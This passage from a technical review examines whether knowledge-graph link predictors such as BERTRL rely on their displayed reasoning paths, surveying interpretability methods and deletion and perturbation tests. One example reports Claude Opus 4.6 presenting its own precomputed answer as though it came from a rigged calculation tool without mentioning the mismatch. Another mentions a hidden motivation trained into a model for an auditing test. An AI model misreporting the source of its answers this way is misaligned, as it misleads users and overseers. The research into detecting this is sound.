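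In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital and led to "Austin". In knowledge graph notation, this path is (Dallas, located in, Texas) followed by (Texas, capital, Austin). A layperson can read it once the researchers have named the features. The diagram also had a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used the two facts and an association between the cities at the same time.

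Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence of faithfulness, because the diagram had predicted the new answer, and it is the kind of evidence needed to support premise 4.

Such checks matter because interpretability methods can find patterns where there is nothing to find. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got "significant" brain activity from a standard analysis. Méloux and colleagues report that several kinds of interpretability method, including some causal analyses, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They want researchers to test each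 explanation against explicit alternatives. The switch to Sacramento provides such a test, which a diagram with sensible labels does not.

Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic said at the time that a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort. The Jacobian lens takes less work but reads out only the intermediate concept. It estimates how small changes at one layer affect the model's later output, and uses this to turn the layer's activity into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report as a preliminary result that an improved version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. If "Texas" appeared on the list, it would suggest that the model went through Texas, but it would not show which relations connected Texas to the question and the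 answer.

### Translating internal activity into text

The newest techniques give their results in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA*, for example, trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about the activations of the first. This requires training examples with known answers, but nobody has a general set of correct answers about what a model's activations contain.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need correct answers for training. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a vector of activations and writes a description of it, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to carry information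 about the activations. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

One of their cases closely resembles a conflict between a path and a memory. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, so anyone who saw only the conversation would have assumed that the answer came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and used that result instead. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that both numbers fed into the final answer and that the earlier one had the stronger effect.

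Editing a description can also change what the model does. While Claude was writing a couplet, a description indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted the original and edited versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The new line ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it in about half of the attempts.

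However, the descriptions contain many invented claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names and details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words. They could check only claims about the input text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is right.

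This weakness is especially serious for link prediction, because a path explains a prediction through specific details, such as which actor or gene it names. A description that correctly conveyed "cancer drugs" but got the name wrong would send the pharmacologist to the wrong literature.

A second obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the system generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, and training it takes reinforcement learning on two copies of the model. In a test reported on the same page, an automated investigator had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the system's descriptions and in under 3% without them.

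Research priorities have still moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Lindsey considers monitors that inspect activations more urgent now because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic has already used the text descriptions to audit models such as Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but it tries to confirm the findings by other methods before fully trusting them, and it considers the descriptions too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. A monitor for misconduct can be useful if it identifies the general theme, so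 success at monitoring would not mean the tools are precise enough to explain a single predicted fact.

### How the explanations compare

The table sets these techniques beside BERTRL's path. "Coverage" means the predictions for which each can currently give an explanation.

| Technique | What a reader gets | Evidence that it is faithful | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTRL's path | A short chain of facts | The path was in the input; no test of reliance in the original paper | Almost none beyond the prediction | Every candidate with a path |
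| eXpath | One to four facts, with paths | Retraining without the facts lowers the ranking; the paths are untested | Low to produce, higher to check | Embedding models; tested on facts they predicted well |
| LinkLogic | About two paths | Mean R² of 0.29 for true facts | Under ten seconds | Embedding models; little for triples with low scores |
| Training-data attribution | Passages of training text | Further training on the passages makes the answer more likely | High for large models | Models whose training text is available |
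| Causal tracing | A heat map, for specialists | Restoring activations restores the answer, but the location is a poor guide to editing | Many runs per fact | Facts the model recalls correctly |
| Linear probe | A score for a whole relation | Predicts generalisation and some errors | Low | Relations with enough known examples |
| Circuit tracing | A labelled diagram | Swapping a step changes the answer as predicted | Hours of expert work | About a quarter of prompts tried |
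| Activity-to-text | A few paragraphs | Edits change behaviour about half the time; details are often invented | High | Any activation, with uneven accuracy |

Premise 5 is false for embedding models. eXpath gives a reader facts and paths much like BERTRL's, and Shi and colleagues showed by retraining that the models' predictions depended on the facts. This is better evidence of reliance than Zha and colleagues presented for BERTRL, even though BERTRL takes paths as input and the embedding models do not.

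The premise is closer to true for language models such as KG-BERT. The Dallas example shows that researchers can recover a readable, tested chain from a model's weights, so memorised knowledge doesn't rule this out in principle. But none of the language-model studies described here examined a model fine-tuned for link prediction, and no technique yet produces such a chain on demand. Suppose a triple-only model recommended vincristine for muscle cancer. If its training text contained a relevant study, a keyword search might find it within seconds. If the model had instead inferred the answer from the drug's effect on kidney cancer, someone with access to the weights could spend a day looking for that step and would probably not find it.

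## How to test whether a prediction depends on its path

A path is part of the model's input, so anyone who can run the model can change the path, score the triple again and compare the results. This is much easier than finding a reason in the model's weights, which can take an expert a day. Such tests provide evidence about the third and fourth premises of the argument for paths, which are that the score depends on the path's content and that it does so through the rule a reader would infer. The worked example below applies them to the *Jackie Brown* prediction. All the numbers in it are invented except the original score of 0.95.

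### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for models that pick out part of a text as the reason for a prediction. Write m(x) for the probability the model gives its answer after reading the full text x, and r for the part it picked out:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the probability falls a lot when the reason is removed. A negative value means that the probability rose without the supposed reason. For sufficiency, a low value is the good result, which makes the name confusing. It means that the reason alone gives almost the same probability as the full text.

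Deleting any words can affect a model's prediction, so both measures need a comparison with random deletion. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for randomly chosen words and 0.187 for words chosen by LIME, a method that makes many small changes to a text and fits a simple model to their effects.

The same study shows that a convincing reason can be very different from the one the model used. On clinical trial reports, one network's attention weights, which control how much it uses each word, matched the evidence doctors had marked far better than the words selected by LIME did. But deleting the words with the most attention had essentially no effect (−0.002).

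For BERTRL, x is the question plus one path, and r is the path. If BERT gives 0.95 to the full input, 0.30 to the question alone and 0.90 to the path alone, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Both scores suggest that the prediction depends on the path. However, the path includes the names Chris and *Jackie Brown*, so a model that only associates those two names could also get a good sufficiency score.

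### Changing what the path contains

Replacing parts of the path gives more specific information than deleting it. If s(q, P) is the score for question q with path P, the effect of a change is s(q, P) − s(q, P′), where P′ is the altered path. Some useful changes are:

- Replace a relation. "Chris nominated for same award with Robert" becomes "Chris lives in same country as Robert", which is a much weaker reason to expect them in the same film.
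- Replace an entity so that the chain breaks. The path becomes "Chris nominated for same award with Robert; Alyson acts in film Jackie Brown", which no longer connects Chris to the film.
- Anonymise the names. Invented names replace Chris, Robert and *Jackie Brown* in both the question and the path, so the rule still applies but the model has no memories of these people or the film.
- Contradict the model's memory. The tester picks a film that the model confidently rejects for Chris when there is no path, then supplies a path to it through Robert.

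The last test needs a no-path baseline, which is the same model's score for the same question without a path. The baseline also helps in the other tests because it shows how much of the 0.95 the model could have produced from the names alone.

The table applies the tests to three imaginary models. All three give *Jackie Brown* 0.95 and display the path through Robert, but for different reasons. The first two models have memorised the cast of Film C, which does not include Chris.

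| Text given to the model | Relies on the rule | Relies on the names | Relies on the presence of a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question and path | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Question without a path | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Path without the question | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Relation replaced | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Chain broken with Alyson | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| All names invented | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
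| Film C without a path | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Film C with a path through Robert | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The model that relies on the presence of a path has the highest comprehensiveness, 0.80, although the path's content does not affect its predictions. The rule-following model has 0.65 and the name-based model 0.02. Deletion alone therefore distinguishes the name-based model from the other two, but ranks the presence-based model above the rule-following one. Sufficiency is between 0.01 and 0.05 for all three, so it does not help distinguish them. Replacing the relation or breaking the chain separates the rule-following model from the other two.

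Using both changes also helps with premise 4. A model might use "nominated for same award with" only as a sign that Chris works in film. Its score would then fall when the relation changed but not when Alyson replaced Robert, because the phrase would still be there. If a model joins the two triples, its score should change in both cases.

Real models will probably give mixed results. If the score fell to 0.70 with a different relation and to 0.75 with invented names, both the path and the names would be contributing to the prediction.

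Link prediction produces a ranking, so it also helps to run the tests on the runner-up. Suppose replacing the relation lowers the score of *Jackie Brown* from 0.95 to 0.45 and that of Film A from 0.88 to 0.38. Both scores depend heavily on the path, but the gap between them is still 0.07, so something other than the award nomination decided the order.

### Why a change in score can mislead

BERTRL's training data contained no empty paths. If its score collapses when the path is missing, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of a reason for the prediction. This could be true of the model in the last column of the table. Zha and colleagues describe KG-BERT as BERTRL with an empty path, but it does not solve the problem because they fine-tuned it separately, so its weights are different. A better baseline would be BERTRL fine-tuned with some pathless examples mixed in, so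 that a missing path is not unusual. This changes the model slightly, but it allows a fair comparison within one set of weights.

The maximum rule causes a different problem if the tester deletes the path from the graph instead of from the text, because the program then uses the next-best path. With the invented scores used earlier, *Jackie Brown* would drop to 0.40, the score of the path about the English language. If there were also a path at 0.94, deleting either of the top two would barely change the film's score, but deleting both would lower it by 0.55. If a film has only one path, deleting it gives the film the minimum score, whatever the path contained. Testers should therefore report BERT's score for the altered text separately from the program's score for the candidate.

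Replacing a name with an anonymised one can change the meaning of a sentence as well as its familiarity. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the relations "father" and "mother" as examples, since these depend on attributes of the person named, and concludes that a change in performance after such a swap is not direct evidence of memorisation. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), hiding the figures in a question about the euro led a model to the opposite conclusion, although its initial reasoning had been correct. For *Jackie Brown*, ordinary invented names are safer than labels such as "Person A", which BERT has rarely seen in this kind of sentence.

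Anonymising names can also create the reliance it is meant to detect. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (2025) uses anonymisation to make models rely on the triples they receive, and reports gains of 0.3 to 5.3 points on its attachment test. A high score with invented names shows that the model can use the path when it has nothing else to rely on, but it may still use memorised knowledge instead when the real names are present.

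If anonymising names does not change the results, the model may have had nothing useful to remember. In *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025), false names made little difference to how well models answered questions about small samples of a graph. Memory was probably no use for these questions, since knowing how many countries border France does not help if the sample contains only some of them.

Models that write their own explanations need an additional check, because a model can cite a fact without relying on it. Suppose a tester replaces Robert with Alyson throughout the path, and the model still answers *Jackie Brown* but now writes that Alyson is the reason. The unchanged answer could be legitimate, since the new path supports the film equally well. But if the tester then breaks the chain and the model gives the same answer while still citing Alyson, the citation is poor evidence that the model relies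 on that fact.

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* sorts answers into three groups by source: the graph produced the answer directly, the model combined graph results with its own knowledge, or the model produced the answer from memory. This shows which parts of a system helped produce an answer, but not how much the answer depended on each. BERTRL would belong in the second group whether it relied mostly on the path or mostly on the names.

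The two versions of a test must differ only in the path. If the version with a path also includes an instruction to use only the supplied facts, and the version without one does not, either the path or the instruction could have changed the answer. Canedo had to retract a comparison for this reason.

### Tools that delete parts of a graph

Several recent systems automate these tests. In *KGRAG-Ex*, Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) used a language model to build a graph of 53,411 entities from medical articles. Given an exam question, their program finds the shortest path between the entities mentioned in the question and gives the path to a model as prose. It then removes one entity, relation or triple at a time and checks whether the answer changes.

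One question concerns a baby whose lungs are underdeveloped because there was too little amniotic fluid, which in turn was due to missing kidneys. Is this an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome? The path linked the lung condition to the lack of fluid through persistent pulmonary hypertension, and the model answered "association":

| Part removed from the path | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Association |
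| Pulmonary hypertension | Sequence |
| The relation "has risk factor" | Sequence |
| The whole triple containing that relation | Association |

Doctors call this condition the Potter sequence, so the model was wrong with the full path and right with two damaged versions of it. The last row is odd because removing a relation changed the answer, but removing that relation along with the entities on either side of it did not. The broken sentence may have affected the model more than the missing fact did. The program nevertheless reports to the user that pulmonary hypertension "had the biggest impact on the result".

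Removing whole triples had the greatest effect in 57 of 128 cases from one medical exam dataset and 23 of 37 from another, which is unsurprising because it deletes the most text. Changes near the start of the path also mattered more than later ones. There was no comparison with deleting irrelevant text of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the effect came simply from disrupting the text. The method needs only about 20 model calls per question, compared with more than 60 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that deletes a few words at a time.

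Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, measure how much an answer changes instead of only whether it does. For a part p of the graph:

importance(p) = 1 − similarity(original answer, answer after changing p)

The changes are removing an entity, removing a relation, and replacing an entity's name with a synonym. The program then divides each importance score by the highest one for that question. So if the answer changed at all, even trivially, some part of the graph gets a score of 1.

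Li and colleagues also merge duplicate entities before testing. If "Watson" and "Dr. Watson" are separate entries, removing one leaves much of the same information under the other, so neither seems to matter. On the story of Goldilocks, merging raised their measure of explanation accuracy, an F1 score, from 0.41 to 0.71. (Goldilocks is an awkward choice for a test of reliance, since language models have almost certainly read it in training.)

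XGRAG reached an average F1 of 0.62 when it removed entities, compared with 0.54 for RAG-Ex when it removed words. But these figures are weak evidence of faithfulness, because Li and colleagues counted a part of the graph as truly important if its text resembled the model's answer. For example, the entity "Clothes" counts as important for the answer "They set off to wash clothes". A tool that correctly found that BERTRL relied on Robert could therefore score lower, since "Robert" does not resemble "Jackie Brown". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the standard may be biased and suggest human annotation as an alternative.

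### When several facts support the same answer

Removing one fact at a time misses cases in which either of two facts would be enough. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering*, deal with this by removing groups. They gave a model about 11 pieces of information per question, including passages from Wikipedia, and measured the effect of removing a group S as:

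effect(S) = 0.4 × (loss of correctness) + 0.6 × (change in the answer's meaning)

They then trained a second program, Knot, to predict these effects from the text alone. Knot represents the information in a question as 30 hidden factors and estimates how well each piece covers each factor. If aᵢ is piece i's coverage of a factor, a group of pieces has coverage 1 − ∏(1 − aᵢ) of that factor. Two pieces that each cover a factor at 0.9 together cover it at 0.99, so the second adds only 0.09.

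On 500 test questions, Knot's predictions for groups of pieces had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.262 for estimates based on removing one piece at a time, and 0.577 for Shapley values, which average a piece's effect over many groups, with 16 samples. Removing one piece is the right way to measure the effect of that piece alone, but it is a poor guide to the effect of removing several together.

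Once trained, Knot needs no extra runs of the question-answering model, so its output is a forecast based on other questions. It can suggest which path to test, but it can't replace the test. When Tong and colleagues looked for wrong answers, they used Knot to pick two pieces of information per question, then ran the model again without those pieces and with only those pieces. Among the 10% of answers that looked riskiest, 70% were wrong, compared with about 21% overall. BERTRL usually has few strong paths, so it would be simpler to remove the top two or three together and look at the score.

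### The same measures on a graph

Chang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to graph neural networks that predict links. Their system, Power-Link, learns a weight for every link near the triple and then extracts the paths with the highest weights. The measures are averages over many triples:

Fidelity+ = average of |score on the whole subgraph − score without the explanation|

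Fidelity− = average of |score on the whole subgraph − score on the explanation alone|

A good explanation should have high Fidelity+ and low Fidelity−. Because the formulas use absolute differences, a rise in the score when the explanation is removed counts in the explanation's favour as much as a fall does. ERASER's version keeps the sign, so it distinguishes a rise from a fall.

The "explanation" in these formulas is the full set of link weights, while the reader sees only the extracted paths. Chang and colleagues test the paths with another measure, HΔR, which they describe as the share of triples that rank lower after the program deletes the displayed paths. (The formula they print compares scores instead of ranks, and would count an unchanged score as a fall.)

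The two kinds of measure can disagree sharply. On FB15k-237, Power-Link had a Fidelity+ of 0.699 and a Fidelity− of 0.088 for R-GCN with a TransE scoring function, much better than three rival methods. Yet deleting the top path lowered the rank of only 7.4% of the triples, and deleting the top five lowered the rank of 23.4%. For another network, WGCN with DistMult, deleting the top path lowered the rank of 62.9%, and deleting the top five lowered the rank of 83.6%.

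The network mattered much more than the explanation method. With one path deleted, all four methods scored between 6.4% and 7.4% on the first network and between 55.8% and 62.9% on the second. Some networks seem to depend on individual paths far more than others, so a good result for one path-reading model would not carry over to another.

### Testing the tests

A test of faithfulness is hard to check because nobody normally knows the model's real reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, addressed this by editing models to give them a known reason. A model edited to believe that Rihanna is a researcher should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", and so should a model edited to believe she is a lawyer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second. A good measure applied to the first model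 should score the researcher explanation higher than the lawyer explanation.

They call the share of pairs that a measure gets right its diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Guessing would give 0.50. They tried seven measures on four tasks, using two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The measures apply to written explanations, but several resemble the path tests. These are the results for the ones that alter a model's written reasoning before it answers:

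| Change to the reasoning | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Add mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

No measure was significantly better than chance for every task and model. Replacing the reasoning with dots, which is close to deleting a path, was the best of these on fact-checking for Qwen and the worst for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that truncated text is unfamiliar to the models, as an empty path is to BERTRL. CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that influence an answer with those that influence its explanation, was just as inconsistent, scoring 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen on a task about analogies.

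Paraphrasing was the most reliable method, though its margin was always small. It scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. Unlike deletion, paraphrasing should leave the answer unchanged if the model relies on the meaning of its reasoning, because only the wording changes. A tester could try this in the *Jackie Brown* example by rewriting the path as "Robert and Chris were up for the same award". If the score falls as far as it does when the relation is replaced, the model is reacting to the wording rather than the rule.

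Measures that used the change in probability also did far better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed. On fact-checking, replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 with probabilities and 0.008 without them. Much of this gap probably comes from ties, since a yes-or-no measure can't distinguish two explanations when the answer stays the same for both, and the formula counts ties as failures. For BERTRL, this is a reason to report the fall from 0.95 as well as whether *Jackie Brown* stayed in first place.

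The edits in Zaman and Srivastava's study may not have worked. They mostly made them by stating the new fact in the prompt, then checked whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to each model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, so the "true" reasons for the analogy task are doubtful. They also did not test path-reading link predictors. Researchers could do so by fine-tuning one copy of BERTRL on examples with scrambled names, where only the paths help, and another on examples with scrambled paths, where only the names help. A test of reliance that could not tell these copies apart would not be worth running on the original model.

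## Evidence from models fine-tuned to use a knowledge graph

Zha and colleagues did not run any of these tests on BERTRL. Their closest evidence is a comparison of BERTRL's accuracy with that of KG-BERT, the same BERT model fine-tuned without reasoning paths.

### The same model with and without paths

These are the Hits@1 scores on entities that were not in either model's fine-tuning data. RuleN and GraIL use the graph without a language model. WN18RR, like WN18, records relations between words.

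| Test data | KG-BERT | BERTRL | RuleN | GraIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.436 | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.769 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.341 | 0.541 | 0.415 | 0.390 |
| NELL-995 | 0.244 | 0.715 | 0.638 | 0.554 |

BERTRL beat KG-BERT by a wide margin on all three graphs. On WN18RR, though, the two methods without a language model did about as well as BERTRL, so a method can score that well without pre-training. KG-BERT probably did badly there because it was given no information from the graph.

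BERTRL also beat RuleN and GraIL on the other two graphs. Zha and colleagues attribute this to world knowledge that BERT learned in pre-training, which rule miners and graph networks cannot use. If they are right, part of BERTRL's score on these graphs comes from memorised knowledge that the displayed path does not show.

More training data hardly helped KG-BERT on NELL-995. Its Hits@1 was 0.236 after training on about 1,000 triples and 0.244 after training on all 10,063. BERTRL reached 0.622 with the smaller set. KG-BERT probably gained little because it takes only the triple as input, and extra facts about other entities are of little use for predicting facts about new ones.

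Zha and colleagues also tested both models on relations missing from the training data. They kept only 50 or 100 of the 180 relations in the FB15k-237 training graph. After training on 50, BERTRL's Hits@1 was 0.485 and KG-BERT's was 0.266. After training on 100, the scores were 0.500 and 0.450, so BERTRL's lead fell from 0.219 to 0.050. *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang, 2024) reports that the whole test set has 205 triples, so a gap of 0.05 is at most about ten triples.

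The wording of the relations seems to matter. When trained on 50 relations, BERTRL correctly answered every question about a film's format, and the training data included similarly named relations for a film's genre and language. It correctly answered none of the questions about where an artist came from, and Zha and colleagues found no similar relation in the training data.

These averages don't show whether a particular prediction depended on its path. At the rates in the table, BERTRL would answer 541 of 1,000 FB15k-237 questions correctly, and KG-BERT would answer 341. The paper does not report how many questions both models answered correctly. If BERTRL was right wherever KG-BERT was, a triple-only model could also have given 341 of BERTRL's 541 correct answers, and BERTRL gained the other 200. If the overlap was smaller, BERTRL gained more than 200 correct answers but lost some that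 KG-BERT had right.

*Jackie Brown* could belong to either group. Even if KG-BERT would also have ranked the film first, BERTRL might still have used the path, because the path and memorised knowledge can each be enough to produce the same answer.

### Ranking candidates by distance alone

Some of the average gain may have nothing to do with what the paths contain. Shomer and colleagues found that a formula that ignores relations does surprisingly well on the kind of dataset that Zha and colleagues used. The formula is personalised PageRank, which comes from web search. Imagine someone who starts at the head entity and keeps moving to a random neighbour, but before each step has a probability α of jumping back to the start. A candidate's score is the probability of finding the walker there:

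score(t) = α × sum over k of (1 − α)ᵏ × P(k random moves from the head end at t)

The formula gives longer walks less weight. With α at 0.15, the weight (1 − α)ᵏ is 0.72 for two moves and 0.44 for five, so entities near the head get higher scores. The formula needs no training, and it would rank Chris's candidates in the same order whether the question asked for his films or his place of birth.

The table gives Hits@10 in per cent. The inductive versions are the ones that Zha and colleagues used.

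| Dataset | PageRank | Best trained method |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, full graph | 2.7 | 66.6 |
| FB15k-237, inductive version | 41.2 | 60.7 |
| WN18RR, full graph | 46.2 | 59.9 |
| WN18RR, inductive version | 77.1 | 82.6 |

PageRank averaged 42.7% across the four inductive versions of FB15k-237 that Teru and colleagues built. On one large inductive dataset from another group, it scored 22.5%, while the best trained method scored 14.6%.

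The cause is how researchers cut these datasets out of larger graphs. Teru and colleagues built the training graph from randomly chosen entities and a capped number of their neighbours up to two steps away. They then removed its links from the original graph and built the test graph in the same way from what remained. Removing links lengthens the routes between some pairs of entities more than others. Two entities in a true triple usually have several short routes between them, so they stay close when some of the routes disappear, while unrelated entities have few routes and end up farther apart.

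Shomer and colleagues took the average distance from the head to a false answer and subtracted the average distance from the head to the true one. On WN18RR, the difference was 4.1 steps in the full graph and 6.3 in the inductive versions. Across 25 datasets, the difference had a correlation of 0.87 with PageRank's success.

BERTRL may benefit from the same pattern, because it gives candidates without a path the minimum score, which ranks distant candidates last. If this rule removed 40 of the 50 false candidates for a question (an invented figure), random guessing among the remaining ten and the correct answer would give a Hits@1 of 0.09 instead of 0.02. BERTRL's lead over KG-BERT, which has no such rule, may therefore come partly from checking whether any path exists. This is an inference from how the datasets and scoring work, since Zha and colleagues did not measure the rule's effect.

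The size of the effect is hard to judge because the two papers use different candidates. Shomer and colleagues rank the true answer against every entity in the test graph and count how often it is in the top ten, whereas Zha and colleagues rank it against 50 random entities and count how often it comes first. We can roughly convert the first measure to the second. The FB15k-237 test graph has 1,093 entities. If PageRank ranks the true answer tenth, nine entities rank above it, and the chance that 50 random candidates include none of those nine is about 0.66. PageRank put 41.2% of true answers in the top ten, so on Zha and colleagues' test it should put at least about 27% (0.412 × 0.66) in first place.

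The same calculation for WN18RR gives at least 47%, which is higher than KG-BERT's 43.6%. Both calculated figures are estimates that assume every entity was equally likely to become a false candidate. BERTRL's 54.1% and 75.5% are well above these estimates, so distance is unlikely to explain all of its performance. A simple experiment to measure how much distance explains would be to give KG-BERT the same rule, with the minimum score for candidates that have no path, and compare the two models again. Any lead BERTRL kept would have to come from the text of the paths or from the different training.

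Shomer and colleagues also built new datasets by dividing each graph into dense clusters with few links between them, which changes distances less. On WN18RR, the average Hits@10 of NBFNet, a leading graph network, fell from 72.2% on the old versions to 52.5% on the new ones. Neural LP, which learns rules about paths, fell from 67.6% to 26.4%. But on versions of FB15k-237 with new relations as well as new entities, both methods improved slightly. The new test graphs also differ from the old ones in size and content, so the shortcut may not account for all the changes.

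They left out methods that use text, so BERTRL has no score on the new datasets. They also left out NELL-995, citing earlier research that found most of its triples too generic or meaningless. BERTRL had its largest lead over KG-BERT on NELL-995.

### Scrambling the graph

Changing the graph while keeping the model fixed avoids having to compare two separately trained models. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, using an earlier generation of question-answering systems. These systems answered multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge with triples such as (child, at location, classroom). They also displayed the path with the most attention as the reason for an answer.

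The researchers trained two systems, RN and MHGRN, on the original graph. They then froze the weights and altered every link in the graph in one of five ways:

- Swap relations between randomly chosen links.
- Replace each relation with the one that makes the least sense for its two entities.
- Reconnect each link to an entity that was not a neighbour before.
- Delete all but ten links.
- Let a program choose new relations, after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for keeping the system accurate while it picked from the least sensible options.

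The table gives percentage accuracy on two question sets, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. The bottom row gives the results of a further check, in which a vector of zeros replaced everything the system had computed from the graph.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
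| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Links reconnected | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Links deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations chosen by the program | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Zeros | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, each of the four simple changes removed the gain from the graph, as one would expect if the systems relied on its content. On OpenBookQA, however, the same changes made almost no difference. RN scored 66.8% both with the full graph and with only ten links left.

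The row of zeros suggests why. On OpenBookQA, RN kept 2.8 of its 4.8 points of gain without any information from the graph, and MHGRN kept 4.4 of 6.0. Much of the gain must therefore have come from differences in training rather than from facts supplied with the question. The same could be true of BERTRL and KG-BERT, which Zha and colleagues also fine-tuned separately.

The program that chose new relations made the graph nearly nonsensical but kept about half of the gain on CommonsenseQA. Because the program searched for changes that would preserve accuracy, this result shows only that a nonsensical graph can improve accuracy, not that most do. The program's choices may have contained a signal that the systems could use but people could not recognise, which would violate premise 4.

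Raman and colleagues then asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN displayed for 30 questions it had answered correctly. One question says that James chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal, and asks what type he chose instead. With the original graph, the path was that "print" is an antonym of "handwritten". With the program's graph, it was that "print" does not desire "handwritten". Ratings ran from 0 to 1, for whether the path made sense and for whether it was relevant to the question and answer:

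| Questions | Graph | Makes sense | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Original | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| CommonsenseQA | Chosen by the program | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| OpenBookQA | Original | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| OpenBookQA | Chosen by the program | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Even for the original graph, these ratings are far below the 84% that annotators gave BERTRL's paths. One reason may be that the raters saw the best path for every answer option, including the wrong ones, and a path to a wrong answer is seldom relevant. The raters also agreed only slightly. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about how good the paths were, but they show that a system can answer correctly while displaying paths that people cannot use.

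The researchers found a similar pattern in systems that recommend films. They measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that a system scores a film the user chose above one the user did not. For one system, KGCN, AUC was 91.3% without a graph, 96.6% with the original graph and 96.2% when every film had random neighbours. Random neighbours lowered RippleNet's AUC more, from 97.5% to 92.1%.

None of these results transfers directly to BERTRL. In RN and MHGRN, BERT receives only the question and the answer, while a separate network turns the graph into a vector. The model joins this vector to BERT's output vector just before computing the final score, so BERT never receives the word "antonym". In BERTRL, BERT receives the path and the question together and can compare them word by word.

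### Triples as text

A more recent study, *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026), suggests that reading the graph as text makes a large difference. The researchers used FactKG, a set of 108,675 claims about entities in DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia. The task is to decide whether the graph supports or refutes each claim. They fine-tuned BERT on each claim followed by a text version of the triples one step away from the entities it mentions.

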